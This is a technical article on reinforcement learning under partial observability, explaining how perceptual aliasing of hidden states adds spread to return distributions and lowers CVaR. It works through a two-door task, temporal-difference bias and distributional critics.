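# How partially observed agents mistake hidden states for environmental risk

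## Partial observability, return distributions and risk measures

Under partial observability, an agent has to act without seeing everything that affects the outcome. For example, a glass cooktop looks the same when it is cold as it does a minute after being switched off, when it can still burn a hand. The person who cooked the meal knows whether it is hot. A visitor who has touched many such cooktops, and judges them only by appearance, can only conclude that they burn people occasionally and at random. The visitor has mistaken a hidden fact about the cooktop's current state for randomness in the environment, when remembering whether it had just been used would have revealed that state.

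A reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, can also mistake hidden states for environmental risk. Some agents learn to avoid actions that occasionally have very bad outcomes. To do this, an agent must estimate how outcomes vary, and its estimate depends on what it can see and remember.

### Hidden states, histories and beliefs

The usual model of a fully observable problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that earlier states and actions don't help predict the next state once the current state and action are known.

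A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, keeps all of this but hides the state from the agent. After each action the agent receives only an observation $o$, with probability $p(o \mid s',a)$. A POMDP consists of states, actions, observations, transition probabilities, observation probabilities and rewards, together with a starting distribution over states and a discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much later rewards count. *Perseus* (Spaan and Vlassis, 2005) traces partial observability to two sources. Sensors may reach only part of the environment, so that several states give the same reading, or they may be noisy, so that one state gives different readings. The cooktop is an example of the first, because its black glass always looks the same, whether hot or cold.

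What the agent has to go on is its history,

$$h_t=(o_0,a_0,o_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t).$$

A memoryless agent chooses its action and estimates its future return from $o_t$ alone, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats as the naive case. A history-based agent uses $h_t$ or some summary of it. If two states give the same observation, a memoryless agent must follow the same rule in both. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that even knowing the best action in every state would not help such an agent, because it cannot tell which state it is in.

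The ideal summary of a history is the belief state $b$, the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has observed and done so far. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, the agent updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s')=\frac{p(o\mid s',a)\sum_{s}p(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''}p(o\mid s'',a)\sum_{s}p(s''\mid s,a)\,b(s)}.$$

Suppose the visitor gives a 40% chance to the cooktop being hot and then waits ten minutes. In that time, a hot cooktop becomes safe with probability one half, and a cold one stays cold. The sum in the numerator gives the belief after the wait, which is 0.2 for "hot" and 0.8 for "cold". The visitor then smells cooking, a smell that is present 90% of the time when the cooktop is hot and 30% of the time when it is not. The numerator is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for "hot" and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for "cold", so the new belief in "hot" is 0.18/0.42, or about 0.43.

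An agent that maximizes expected reward can act optimally on its belief state alone. *Reinforcement Learning under State and Outcome Uncertainty* (Preuett, Zhang and Ahmad, 2026) relies on the standard result that any POMDP can be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are the beliefs. Updating those beliefs requires the transition and observation probabilities. *Learning What to Memorize* (Demir, 2021) separates work that assumes the agent knows these probabilities from work in which the agent receives only observations and must estimate the state itself.

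Agents in this second position rely on learned or improvised memory. The simplest is a fixed window of recent observations and actions, which works as long as the relevant observation is still in the window. A recurrent network instead keeps a vector that it updates with each new observation. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) compares a recurrent network with a context of 32 steps to an agent that received the four most recent observations and actions. Both use history, but they can differ in which hidden states they can identify. A learned summary may also be adequate for one purpose and not for another. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that the agent needs to choose the safe action.

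### Perceptual aliasing

Perceptual aliasing occurs when two or more hidden states produce the same observation but differ in what will happen or in what the agent should do. *Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a POMDP whose observation function maps several states to one observation. Spaan and Vlassis use the term more narrowly, for places that look alike but require different actions. The wider definition is more useful for questions of risk because two states can call for the same action and still have very different prospects.

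An early use of the term "perceptual aliasing" is in Whitehead and Ballard's *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning* (1990), which studied agents that direct their own attention. *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) illustrates the problem with a block-stacking robot. The robot described the scene in 20 bits, most of them about the two objects it was attending to, so quite different piles of blocks could produce the same description.

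In their simplest example, seven states in a row lead to a goal with a reward of 5,000, and each further step from the goal multiplies a state's value by 0.8. The agent cannot distinguish the state five steps from the goal, worth 2,048, from the state two steps away, worth 4,000, so it learns a single estimate between the two values. Learning fails even though the right move in both states is towards the goal. To an agent four steps from the goal, the merged state behind it looks better than the state ahead, so it learns to turn back. It then rarely gets to within two steps of the goal, so the merged estimate drops until going forward looks better again, and the cycle repeats without the policy ever settling.

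Whitehead and Ballard's remedy was to avoid aliased states. Their algorithm assumed a deterministic world, in which the return from a correctly perceived state should eventually stop falling below the agent's prediction. Whenever an estimate proved too high, the agent took this as a sign of aliasing and reset the estimate to zero. They had first tried a less drastic rule from John Grefenstette, which subtracts the variance of past returns from their mean. It performed poorly on block stacking, partly because an agent visits some of the merged states more often than others, so even a badly aliased state can show a small variance. Subtracting variance is a crude form of risk aversion, so the earliest work on aliasing had already tried risk aversion as a remedy.

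Later work gave agents memory. Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, considered a robot that can see only forward and must decide whether to back up, which depends on whether a battery charger is behind it. Chrisman's agent learned a probabilistic model to keep track of what it couldn't see. McCallum, in *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 1994), proposed a cruder but faster method. The agent stores all its past experience, finds the moments whose preceding observations, actions and rewards best match the present ones, and averages what followed. On a simulated spaceship-docking task in which some sensors gave wrong readings 30% of the time, this agent found a good policy, though not quite an optimal one, in under 1,000 steps, compared with almost 8,000 for Chrisman's method.

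When the best-matching moments had led to very different outcomes, McCallum's agent could not distinguish noise, which it should average away, from structure that a closer match would have revealed. McCallum believed this was the most important reason the agent sometimes missed the best policy.

An agent with perfect sensors can still alias states if its internal representation is coarse. The agent in *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (Jodogne and Piater, 2007) began with every camera image in a single class, which aliases everything, and split classes wherever a statistical analysis of its rewards pointed to a mixture.

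### Returns and their distribution

The return is the discounted sum of rewards from now to the end of the episode,

$$G_t=\sum_{i\ge 0}\gamma^{i}\,r_{t+i+1},$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value of a situation is its expected return. An agent that knew the value of every available action could simply take the best one, and most of reinforcement learning consists of ways to estimate these values.

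A value is a single number that leaves out how much returns vary from one episode to the next. The return distribution includes this variation because it gives the probabilities of the different returns, and distributional reinforcement learning methods estimate it directly. In a fully observable problem, the randomness comes from rewards and transitions. For a POMDP, Preuett and colleagues add the unobserved state, the observations and the sensing process as sources of randomness, so they condition the return distribution on a belief. One could also condition it on a single observation, a history or the true state. Each choice gives a different distribution for the same moment in the same environment, so "the return distribution" is ambiguous unless one specifies what it is conditioned on.

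### Conditional value at risk

An agent that maximises value pays no attention to the shape of the return distribution. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, give the example of a self-driving car that improves its mean travel time by accepting a small probability of collision. Risk-averse agents replace the mean with a quantity that gives bad outcomes more weight. A common choice is conditional value at risk, or CVaR: the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, define it for a return $Z$ as

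$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(Z)\,d\beta,$$

where the value at risk $\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(Z)$ is the smallest number $z$ such that the return is at most $z$ with probability at least $\beta$.

Take ten equally likely returns:

−14, −2, 5, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10.

The mean of the listed returns is 5, which is also their CVaR at $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=0.2$, the CVaR is the average of the worst two returns, (−14 − 2)/2 = −8. At $\alpha=0.25$, the third-worst return also enters, with half weight: (−14 − 2 + 2.5)/2.5 = −5.4. If the agent is offered a certain return of 4 instead, it declines if it maximises the mean but accepts if it maximises the CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$. It also accepts at any other $\alpha$ below about 0.83, the level at which the CVaR of the list equals 4.

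Two other forms of the definition turn up often. One, which Muni and colleagues take from the work behind Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, turns CVaR into a search for the best threshold $\eta$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\sup_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-Z)_+\big]\right\},$$

where $(\eta-Z)_+$ is the amount by which the return falls short of $\eta$, or zero if it does not. For the list above, $\eta=0$ is one of the best thresholds at $\alpha=0.2$. The average shortfall is (14 + 2)/10 = 1.6, and 0 − 1.6/0.2 is again −8. The other form, which Godbout and Durand work with, is the mean under the most pessimistic reweighting of the outcomes that multiplies no probability by more than $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.2$ the limit is a factor of five, which is just enough to raise the two worst returns from a probability of 0.1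 each to 0.5 each.

Conventions for the CVaR level differ. Here a smaller $\alpha$ means more caution. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) uses the upper tail of losses, so a larger level means more caution, and a CVaR at level 0.9 refers to the hardest 10% of tasks.

The timing of the risk measure also matters. Static CVaR applies it once, to the return of the whole episode. Nested CVaR applies it again at every step, which is easier to compute, but Muni and colleagues warn that the result need not describe the lower tail of the overall return and often leads to overly conservative behaviour. Under static CVaR, the best policy may depend on history even when the agent sees the full state, because how much risk is acceptable depends on how much reward the agent has already collected. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in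 2011 that adding a running record of that reward to the state allows an optimal policy without further memory. Memory can therefore improve an agent's static CVaR even when no state is hidden, and researchers who find such an improvement have to rule out this explanation before concluding that memory resolved aliasing.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning researchers usually divide a model's uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty can be reduced with more training data, while aleatoric uncertainty cannot, given the model's inputs. For example, ten tosses of a coin with unknown bias give only a rough idea of how often it lands heads, but ten thousand give a very good one, so the epistemic uncertainty shrinks. If the coin is fair, the aleatoric uncertainty remains, because the next toss is still as unpredictable as the first.

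Many authors describe the same division by its causes. Wang and colleagues, for instance, describe aleatoric uncertainty as randomness in the environment and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the model. The two ways of describing the division agree as long as the inputs identify the state. The words "given the model's inputs" become important once the state is hidden, because changing the inputs can then change how much uncertainty is irreducible even though the environment stays the same.

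### Learning from whole returns and from the next estimate

An agent can learn values in two basic ways. Monte Carlo estimation waits until the episode ends, computes the return that actually followed each situation, and averages these returns over many episodes. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. After one step it adds the reward it has just received to the discounted estimate for the next situation, and moves the current estimate a little way towards that sum:

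$$V(x_t)\leftarrow V(x_t)+\lambda\big[r_{t+1}+\gamma V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)\big],$$

where $x_t$ is whatever the agent takes as its input and $\lambda$ is a small learning rate. Suppose the current estimate is 3, the reward is 1, the estimate for the next situation is 6, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 and the estimate moves from 3 to 3.34. If the episode went badly after that and the whole return came to only 2, a Monte Carlo update with the same learning rate would have moved the estimate down, to 2.9. Whitehead and Ballard describe a range of methods in between, which count the actual rewards for $n$ steps and then fall back on an estimate. The larger $n$ is, the less the method leans on its own predictions.

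Temporal-difference learning lets an agent improve during an episode, and one of its main algorithms, Q-learning, provably finds the best policy for ordinary Markov decision processes under suitable conditions. The proof requires the input $x_t$ to be a Markov state, which an aliased observation is not. In the row of seven states, for example, an agent that starts each trial at the far end and always walks towards the goal passes through the merged state twice, once at each position. Monte Carlo estimation averages the two true returns, giving (2,048 + 4,000)/2 = 3,024.

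One-step temporal-difference learning gives a different estimate. At the position two steps from the goal, its target is 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000. At the position five steps away, the target depends, through the estimates for the next two states, on the merged estimate $V$ itself, so it is $0.8^3V=0.512V$. The estimate settles where it equals the average of the two targets, $V=(4{,}000+0.512V)/2$, which gives about 2,688.

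The error also spreads to states that the agent perceives correctly. The states three and six steps from the goal have true values of 3,200 and 1,638, which Monte Carlo estimation recovers. But both lead directly to the merged observation, so temporal-difference learning assigns them the same value, 0.8 × 2,688, or about 2,151. An agent four steps from the goal then turns back, because the state behind it is valued at 2,688 and the state ahead at 2,151.

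## How hidden states add spread to the return distribution

Nothing in the row of seven states is random, but for an agent that walks straight to the goal, the return distribution at the merged observation has two equally likely values, 2,048 and 4,000. All of that spread comes from the agent not knowing which state it is in. Most environments also contain randomness, and the return distribution combines both sources of spread. A task with two doors is small enough that we can separate the two sources by hand.

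### The two-door task

Each episode starts with a cue, "left" or "right" with equal probability, which shows the agent which of two doors is good. The agent then walks to a junction that looks the same after either cue, where it can open the left door, open the right door or take a safe exit. The good door gives a reward of +10 with probability 0.9 and −4 otherwise. The bad door always gives −4, and the exit always gives +2. There is no discounting, so the return equals this reward.

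An agent that remembers the cue can open the good door every time, for an average reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 8.6. A memoryless agent can't do this, because the left door is good in only half of all episodes. If it opens that door, it receives +10 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and −4 with probability 0.55. The mean is 2.3 and the variance is 0.45 × 0.55 × 14² = 48.51, where 14 is the difference between the two rewards.

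The general rule is to take all the moments at which the agent observes $o$, sort them by hidden state, and add up the states' return distributions in proportion:

$$p(G\mid o)=\sum_{s}\Pr(s\mid o)\,p(G\mid s).$$

This assumes a fixed action followed by a memoryless policy. An agent with memory could behave differently in the same hidden state based on what it remembered, so its return would depend on more than $s$.

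Preuett and colleagues use the same mixture for agents that track beliefs. For each plan, their method stores one return distribution per hidden state. The return distribution at a belief is the average of these distributions, weighted by the belief's probabilities, so a new observation changes only the weights. For a memoryless agent at the junction, both weights are always one half.

These weights depend on the agent's policy as well as on the environment, so the odds behind a door can appear to change when a memoryless agent changes its behaviour. If the agent could also leave at the cue, and did so half the time after "right", two thirds of its arrivals at the junction would have the good door on the left. Opening left would then pay +10 with probability 0.6, and its mean would be 4.4 instead of 2.3, although neither door had changed. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision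 Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact expression. The weight on $s$ is the number of visits to $s$ that produce $o$ under the current policy, with later visits discounted, divided by the same count for all visits that produce $o$.

### Splitting the variance

By the law of total variance, the variance of a mixture is the average variance within the states plus the variance between their means:

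$$\operatorname{Var}(G\mid o)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(G\mid s)\,\big|\,o\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid s]\,\big|\,o\big).$$

The average variance within states is the outcome noise, which remains even when the state is known. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 14² = 17.64 for the good door and zero for the bad door, so the outcome noise of opening left is 8.82. The variance between the means is the aliasing spread. The two means, 8.6 and −4, each lie 6.3 from the overall mean of 2.3, so the aliasing spread is 6.3² = 39.69, or 82% of the total variance.

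*STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025), a benchmark that adds controlled kinds of randomness to Atari games, applies the same split to the next state instead of the return. It calls the variance within states "true aleatoric uncertainty" and describes the variance between states as "purely an artifact of perception". This use of "aleatoric" is narrower than the definition based on the model's inputs. Under that definition, the whole 48.51 is aleatoric if the junction is the only input, because more training data reduces neither part.

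How much of the aliasing spread memory could remove depends on how well the history identifies the state. Suppose the cue is right only 80% of the time. Splitting the variance by history gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(G\mid o)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(G\mid h)\,\big|\,o\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid h]\,\big|\,o\big).$$

Within a single history, the variance splits again by state. Under a fixed memoryless policy the history says nothing more about the return once the state is known, so

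$$\operatorname{Var}(G\mid h)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(G\mid s)\,\big|\,h\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid s]\,\big|\,h\big).$$

Substituting this into the equation above leaves three terms:

$$\operatorname{Var}(G\mid o)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(G\mid s)\,\big|\,o\big]}_{\text{outcome noise}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[G\mid s]\mid h)\,\big|\,o\big]}_{\text{spread that history leaves}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid h]\,\big|\,o\big)}_{\text{spread that history removes}}.$$

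The memory-removable spread is the part of the aliasing spread that history removes. After the cue "left", opening left has a mean return of 0.8 × 8.6 − 0.2 × 4 = 6.08. After "right", the mean is 0.2 × 8.6 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.48. Each is 3.78 from the overall mean of 2.3, so the memory-removable spread is 3.78² = 14.29. History leaves 0.8 × 0.2 × 12.6² = 25.40, where 12.6 is the difference between the two doors' means. A cue that is correct 80% of the time therefore removes only 36% of the aliasing spread. In general, a cue that is correct with probability $q$ removes a fraction $(2q-1)^2$ of it.

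These figures describe an agent that opens left regardless of what it remembers. If it remembers a reliable cue and opens the matching door, the variance of its return at the junction falls to 17.64, all of it outcome noise. There is more outcome noise than before because the agent never opens the bad door, which always gives the same reward.

### A twin task with the same distribution

A twin of the two-door task has the same cue, junction and exit, but no good or bad door. Each door gives a reward of +10 with probability 0.45 and −4 with probability 0.55, whatever the cue was. For an agent that opens the left door, the variance at the junction divides as follows.

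| Task | Total variance | Outcome noise | Spread that history leaves | Spread that history removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two doors, cue always right | 48.51 | 8.82 | 0 | 39.69 |
| Two doors, cue right 80% of the time | 48.51 | 8.82 | 25.40 | 14.29 |
| Two doors, cue right 50% of the time | 48.51 | 8.82 | 39.69 | 0 |
| Twin | 48.51 | 48.51 | 0 | 0 |

The total is the same in every row, and so is the entire return distribution: +10 with probability 0.45 and −4 with probability 0.55. Anything computed from this distribution alone, such as its variance, entropy or CVaR at any level, is therefore also the same in every row. More return data or a better estimator would not help distinguish the tasks, because they differ in how cues and rewards are related. After a reliable "left", opening left gives +10 in 90% of episodes, compared with 45% in the twin.

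The difference matters to an agent deciding whether to use memory. Memory raises the best average return from 2.3 to 8.6 when the cue is reliable, but does not raise it in the twin.

Atari games can contain the same ambiguity. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy blocks. In one of Barsainyan and colleagues' versions, the ball has a 15% chance of bouncing off a block without destroying it or scoring. Other versions make blocks invisible or cover part of the screen. The benchmark's designers can label each kind of uncertainty correctly because they added it themselves. But if 15% of blocks, chosen at random, looked normal but were unbreakable, the reward for hitting a block for the first time would have the same distribution as in the version with random failures. Only an agent that remembered which blocks had survived a hit could discover that those blocks never break.

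### Why mixing lowers CVaR

A mixture's mean is the average of its components' means. Its CVaR is never above the average of their CVaRs and is often well below it. To prove this, write $w_s$ for $\Pr(s\mid o)$, $Z_s$ for the return in state $s$, and $Z$ for the return given only the observation. For any threshold $\eta$, the average shortfall of the mixture is the weighted average of the states' shortfalls. The weights sum to one, so

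$$\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-Z)_+\big]=\sum_s w_s\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-Z_s)_+\big]\Big\}\le\sum_s w_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_s).$$

The inequality holds because $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_s)$ is the highest value that the expression in braces can take for any threshold. Since this is true for every $\eta$, it is true for the best one, and therefore

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)\le\sum_s w_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_s).$$

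The two sides can differ because the mixture must use one threshold for all states, whereas each state can use its own best threshold when considered separately.

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves a result that leads to the same inequality. It writes the mixture's CVaR as a minimum over ways of shifting weight between the states, with the CVaR level in each state adjusted to match. Leaving the weights unchanged is one of these ways and gives the right-hand side of the inequality, so the mixture's CVaR cannot exceed that side. The decomposition is valid for evaluating a fixed policy, but Hau and colleagues warn that it can fail when an algorithm uses it to choose the best action separately in each state, as several published algorithms do.

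The proof also works with histories in place of states, because the return distribution at an observation is also a mixture over the histories that lead there. The return distribution after a history is in turn a mixture over states. So for a fixed action, conditioning on more information can raise the average CVaR but cannot lower it. The table gives the CVaR of opening left, averaged over the two cues for estimates that use them.

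| CVaR level $\alpha$ | Junction only | Junction and 80% cue | Junction and reliable cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4 | −4 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −4 | −0.92 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

At $\alpha=0.2$ the 80% cue makes no difference. Even after the cue "left", opening left loses 28% of the time, so the worst fifth of returns are still all losses.

The inequality holds on average, so more information can still make a particular situation look worse. For example, opening left has a positive mean return when judged from the junction alone, but is certain to lose after a reliable "right" cue. A better estimate also doesn't change the rewards. An agent that always opens left loses in 55% of episodes whatever it remembers, so the CVaR of its return, measured before the cue, stays the same. The agent benefits only if it acts on the estimate, for instance by opening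 a good door with a CVaR of 3 at $\alpha=0.2$ when it would otherwise have taken the exit for a reward of 2.

Mixing return distributions can lower CVaR below that of every component. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives an example with a guaranteed payment of 5 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. At $\alpha=0.2$ both have a CVaR of 5. Choosing between them with a fair coin lowers the CVaR to 3.75, and choosing the guaranteed payment with probability one ninth lowers it to 2.78. The player in the example randomises on purpose, but two hidden states with the same probabilities would produce the same return distribution, so an aliased observation can look riskier than any of the states that produce it.

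Aliasing resembles tossing a coin to choose between two assets and putting all the money into one of them, which adds the coin toss to the existing risks. This differs from the usual advice to reduce risk by spreading money over several investments, because someone who puts half their money into each asset averages the two payments. Acciaio and Svindland (2013) explain this difference in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?* They show that CVaR, which they call average value at risk, never treats such a toss as reducing risk. They also construct risk measures that satisfy the standard axioms but can treat a toss as reducing risk.

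Aliasing can move value at risk, the plain quantile, in the opposite direction. If the left door is bad in only 10% of episodes, opening it loses with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19. Its value at risk at level 0.2 is therefore +10, and an agent using this measure would overlook the bad state. If the state were known, the value at risk would be +10 for a good door and −4 for a bad one, which averages 8.6.

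Some algorithms use the CVaR inequality deliberately. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) train a small off-road car using several networks that each predict a return distribution. They combine the predictions into a mixture and maximise its CVaR. The "CVaR gap", their term for how far the mixture's CVaR falls below the average of the networks' separate CVaRs, makes the car more cautious where the networks disagree. Their proof treats the mixture as a weighted sum of returns, as in the divided investment, but the inequality they state is correct. The networks' disagreement should shrink as the car gathers experience. An aliased observation produces the same kind of gap, but more experience does not close it unless the agent's inputs change.

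### The effective MDP

The distributions so far are the ones that Monte Carlo estimation would learn from whole returns. An agent that learns from its next estimate makes a further error. Allen and colleagues work out what one-step temporal-difference learning converges to when it treats observations as states. The agent learns the correct values for a different environment, which they call the effective MDP. Its states are the observations, and its transitions and rewards are averages over the hidden states:

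$$T_\Omega(o'\mid o,a)=\sum_{s,s'}\Pr(s\mid o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(o'\mid s'),\qquad R_\Omega(o,a)=\sum_s \Pr(s\mid o)\,r(s,a).$$

The effective MDP behaves as if the environment drew a new hidden state from $\Pr(s\mid o)$ every time the agent observed $o$, regardless of how the agent got there. In the two-door task, the agent would see "left" and walk to the junction, where a fair coin flip would again determine which door was good. The payments from each door would have the same distribution as in the twin task. One-step learning therefore makes the same predictions for both tasks, and they are those of the twin.

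Take a policy that always opens left, and a reliable cue. After "left", this policy loses only 10% of the time. But one-step learning sets the estimate for the cue from the estimate for the junction, where opening left loses 55% of the time, so it predicts a 55% chance of losing at the cue as well. The errors in the other quantities are just as large:

| After the cue "left", when the agent always opens left | True value | One-step prediction |
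|---|---|---|
| Probability of losing | 10% | 55% |
| Mean return | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Variance | 17.64 | 48.51 |
| CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ | 3 | −4 |

After "right" the policy always loses, yet the prediction is again 55%. The cue identifies the hidden state perfectly, so it is not aliased, but the spread at the junction has carried back to the prediction at the cue. An agent that had to decide at the cue whether to go in would misjudge the risk, even though it had the information to get it right.

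Allen and colleagues give a similar example for mean returns. In their maze, a coloured square at the start indicates which way to turn at the end of a corridor. The correct turn gives a reward of 4 and the wrong one −0.1. For a policy that always turns up, the value of the colour that means "up" is 4 by Monte Carlo estimation and 1.95 by one-step temporal-difference learning. Allen and colleagues use this difference to detect partial observability. The same reasoning, applied to the whole return distribution instead of its mean, gives the probabilities in the two-door task.

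Monte Carlo estimation avoids the leak because it averages only the returns that followed each cue. A method that counts two actual rewards before using an estimate would also avoid it here, since the episode would be over by then. The two-reward method would fail if the corridor between the cue and the junction were longer.

### When aliasing is simply noise

Researchers in distributional reinforcement learning noticed early on that state aliasing can look like chance. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) introduced C51, an agent that estimates the probabilities of 51 evenly spaced return values. They tested it on Atari games in a deterministic emulator, but still expected returns to look random to the agent because of state aliasing, a policy that kept changing during learning, and approximation errors.

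In the table-tennis game Pong, C51 predicted a return distribution with two peaks over five consecutive frames around a reward. One peak corresponded to a reward still to come. Bellemare and colleagues explained that the exact timing of the reward depends on the emulator's internal registers, which the agent cannot observe, and called this "intrinsic randomness". In their discussion, they cited the same case as an example of "state aliasing".

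"State aliasing" is the more accurate description because the emulator is deterministic, so the timing isn't random if the registers count as part of the state. The agent's lack of memory also contributed to the two peaks. Its input did not include past rewards, so after receiving the reward it could not rule out that the reward was still to come. Remembering the last reward would have removed that part of the spread, though Bellemare and colleagues did not test this.

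Bellemare and colleagues argued that representing the effects of aliasing explicitly gives the agent a more stable target to learn from, and they did not regard the extra spread as a problem. Their agent, C51, chose actions by their mean returns, but a risk-averse agent with the same two-peaked prediction would give extra weight to the lower peak.

Pong also complicates Barsainyan and colleagues' classification of aliasing, because the screen doesn't show the registers that time its rewards. In their classification, an agent can resolve some aliasing by extracting better features from what it sees, but it needs memory when the aliasing is caused by missing variables. They place standard Atari games in the first group because, they argue, the screen contains all the information about the game.

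An agent could in principle infer those registers from its history, because the registers of a deterministic emulator that always starts in the same condition depend only on the actions taken so far. But the agent would need a complete record of its actions and a near-perfect model of the emulator. A similar argument applies to environments that seem more random. A later version of the emulator rejects the agent's chosen action 25% of the time, but if a deterministic algorithm generates the random numbers used for this, the algorithm's internal state is one more hidden variable.

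*PEGASUS* (2013) shows that any POMDP can be rewritten with deterministic transitions if its state includes all the random numbers that the environment will ever use. For example, the state in the two-door task could include a hidden number between 0 and 1, with the good door giving a reward of +10 whenever the number is below 0.9. The outcome noise of opening left then falls from 8.82 to zero, and the aliasing spread rises from 39.69 to 48.51. Rewriting the twin in the same way turns all of its outcome noise into aliasing spread. The agent's observations, actions and rewards would be exactly the same as before.

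The boundary between outcome noise and aliasing spread therefore depends on how the state is described, but the memory-removable spread doesn't, because it is defined using only observations, histories and returns. With a reliable cue, it is 39.69 in the two-door task and zero in the twin under either description. For an agent, the useful distinction is between aliasing that its history can resolve and aliasing that it can't.

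Aliasing is indistinguishable from noise if the history never changes the odds of the hidden states, that is, if $\Pr(s\mid h)=\Pr(s\mid o)$ for every history the agent could have when it observes $o$. Allen and colleagues prove a related result, that a POMDP is equivalent to a Markov decision process if the hidden states behind each observation always occur in the same proportions, regardless of what came before. The two-door task meets this condition if the cue is uninformative, because the good door is then on the left half the time regardless of what the agent has seen or done, and the episode ends as soon as the agent opens a door. No agent could distinguish this task from the twin.

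The condition fails if the hidden state persists and the agent meets it again. Suppose the good door stayed where it was and the agent could return to the junction. After losing once behind the left door, the agent should lower the probability that this door is good from 50% to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. In the twin, the agent would learn nothing about the next attempt from the same loss.

The condition can also appear to hold only because of how the agent has behaved. If the cue were written on a sign that the agent had to stop to read, an agent that never stopped would have no memory-removable spread in its data. Its history would not help predict what was behind the doors, so the payments would look random.

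## What common uncertainty estimators report when states are aliased

A memoryless agent that always opens the left door receives +10 in 45% of episodes and −4 in the rest. The variance of these rewards is 48.51, of which 39.69 comes from the hidden position of the good door. Researchers estimate such uncertainty as a set of probabilities, a set of quantiles, a single variance, or the disagreement among several networks. To compare these estimators, suppose that each receives only the junction and the action "open left" as input and is trained on unlimited samples of the reward.

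### Critics that learn the whole distribution

An agent's critic estimates returns, and a distributional critic estimates their whole distribution. C51, the Atari agent of Bellemare and colleagues, has a categorical critic, in which the possible returns are fixed and the network learns their probabilities. For each experience, the algorithm takes the distribution it predicts for the next situation, multiplies the returns by the discount factor and adds the reward. The results usually fall between the fixed values, so the algorithm splits each result's probability between the fixed values on either side. If those values are 3.6 and 4, for example, a return of 3.9 gives one quarter of its probability to 3.6 and three quarters to 4. Training then moves the predicted probabilities towards this target.

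Bellemare and colleagues used 51 values from −10 to 10, which include both −4 and 10. At the junction, a critic using this grid converges to a probability of 0.55 for −4 and 0.45 for +10. In longer episodes, rounding to the grid adds some additional spread. C51's predictions for deterministic games were often close to a bell curve instead of concentrated on one or two values, and Bellemare and colleagues thought the grid was responsible.

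A quantile critic works the other way round, with fixed probabilities and learned returns. If it has 20 outputs, each represents 5% of the distribution, at the levels $\tau$ = 0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 0.975. For an observed return $z$ and an estimate $q$, the loss at level $\tau$ is

$$\rho_\tau(z-q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(z-q) & \text{if } z\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-z) & \text{if } z<q.\end{cases}$$

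At $\tau=0.2$, an estimate that is too high costs four times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, which pushes the estimate into the lower tail. For any $q$ between −4 and 10, the average loss at the junction is

$$0.55\,(1-\tau)(q+4)+0.45\,\tau\,(10-q).$$

The loss has slope $0.55-\tau$ in $q$, so it is smallest at −4 when $\tau$ is below 0.55 and at +10 when it is above. Eleven of the 20 outputs converge to −4 and nine to +10, which is again the correct distribution.

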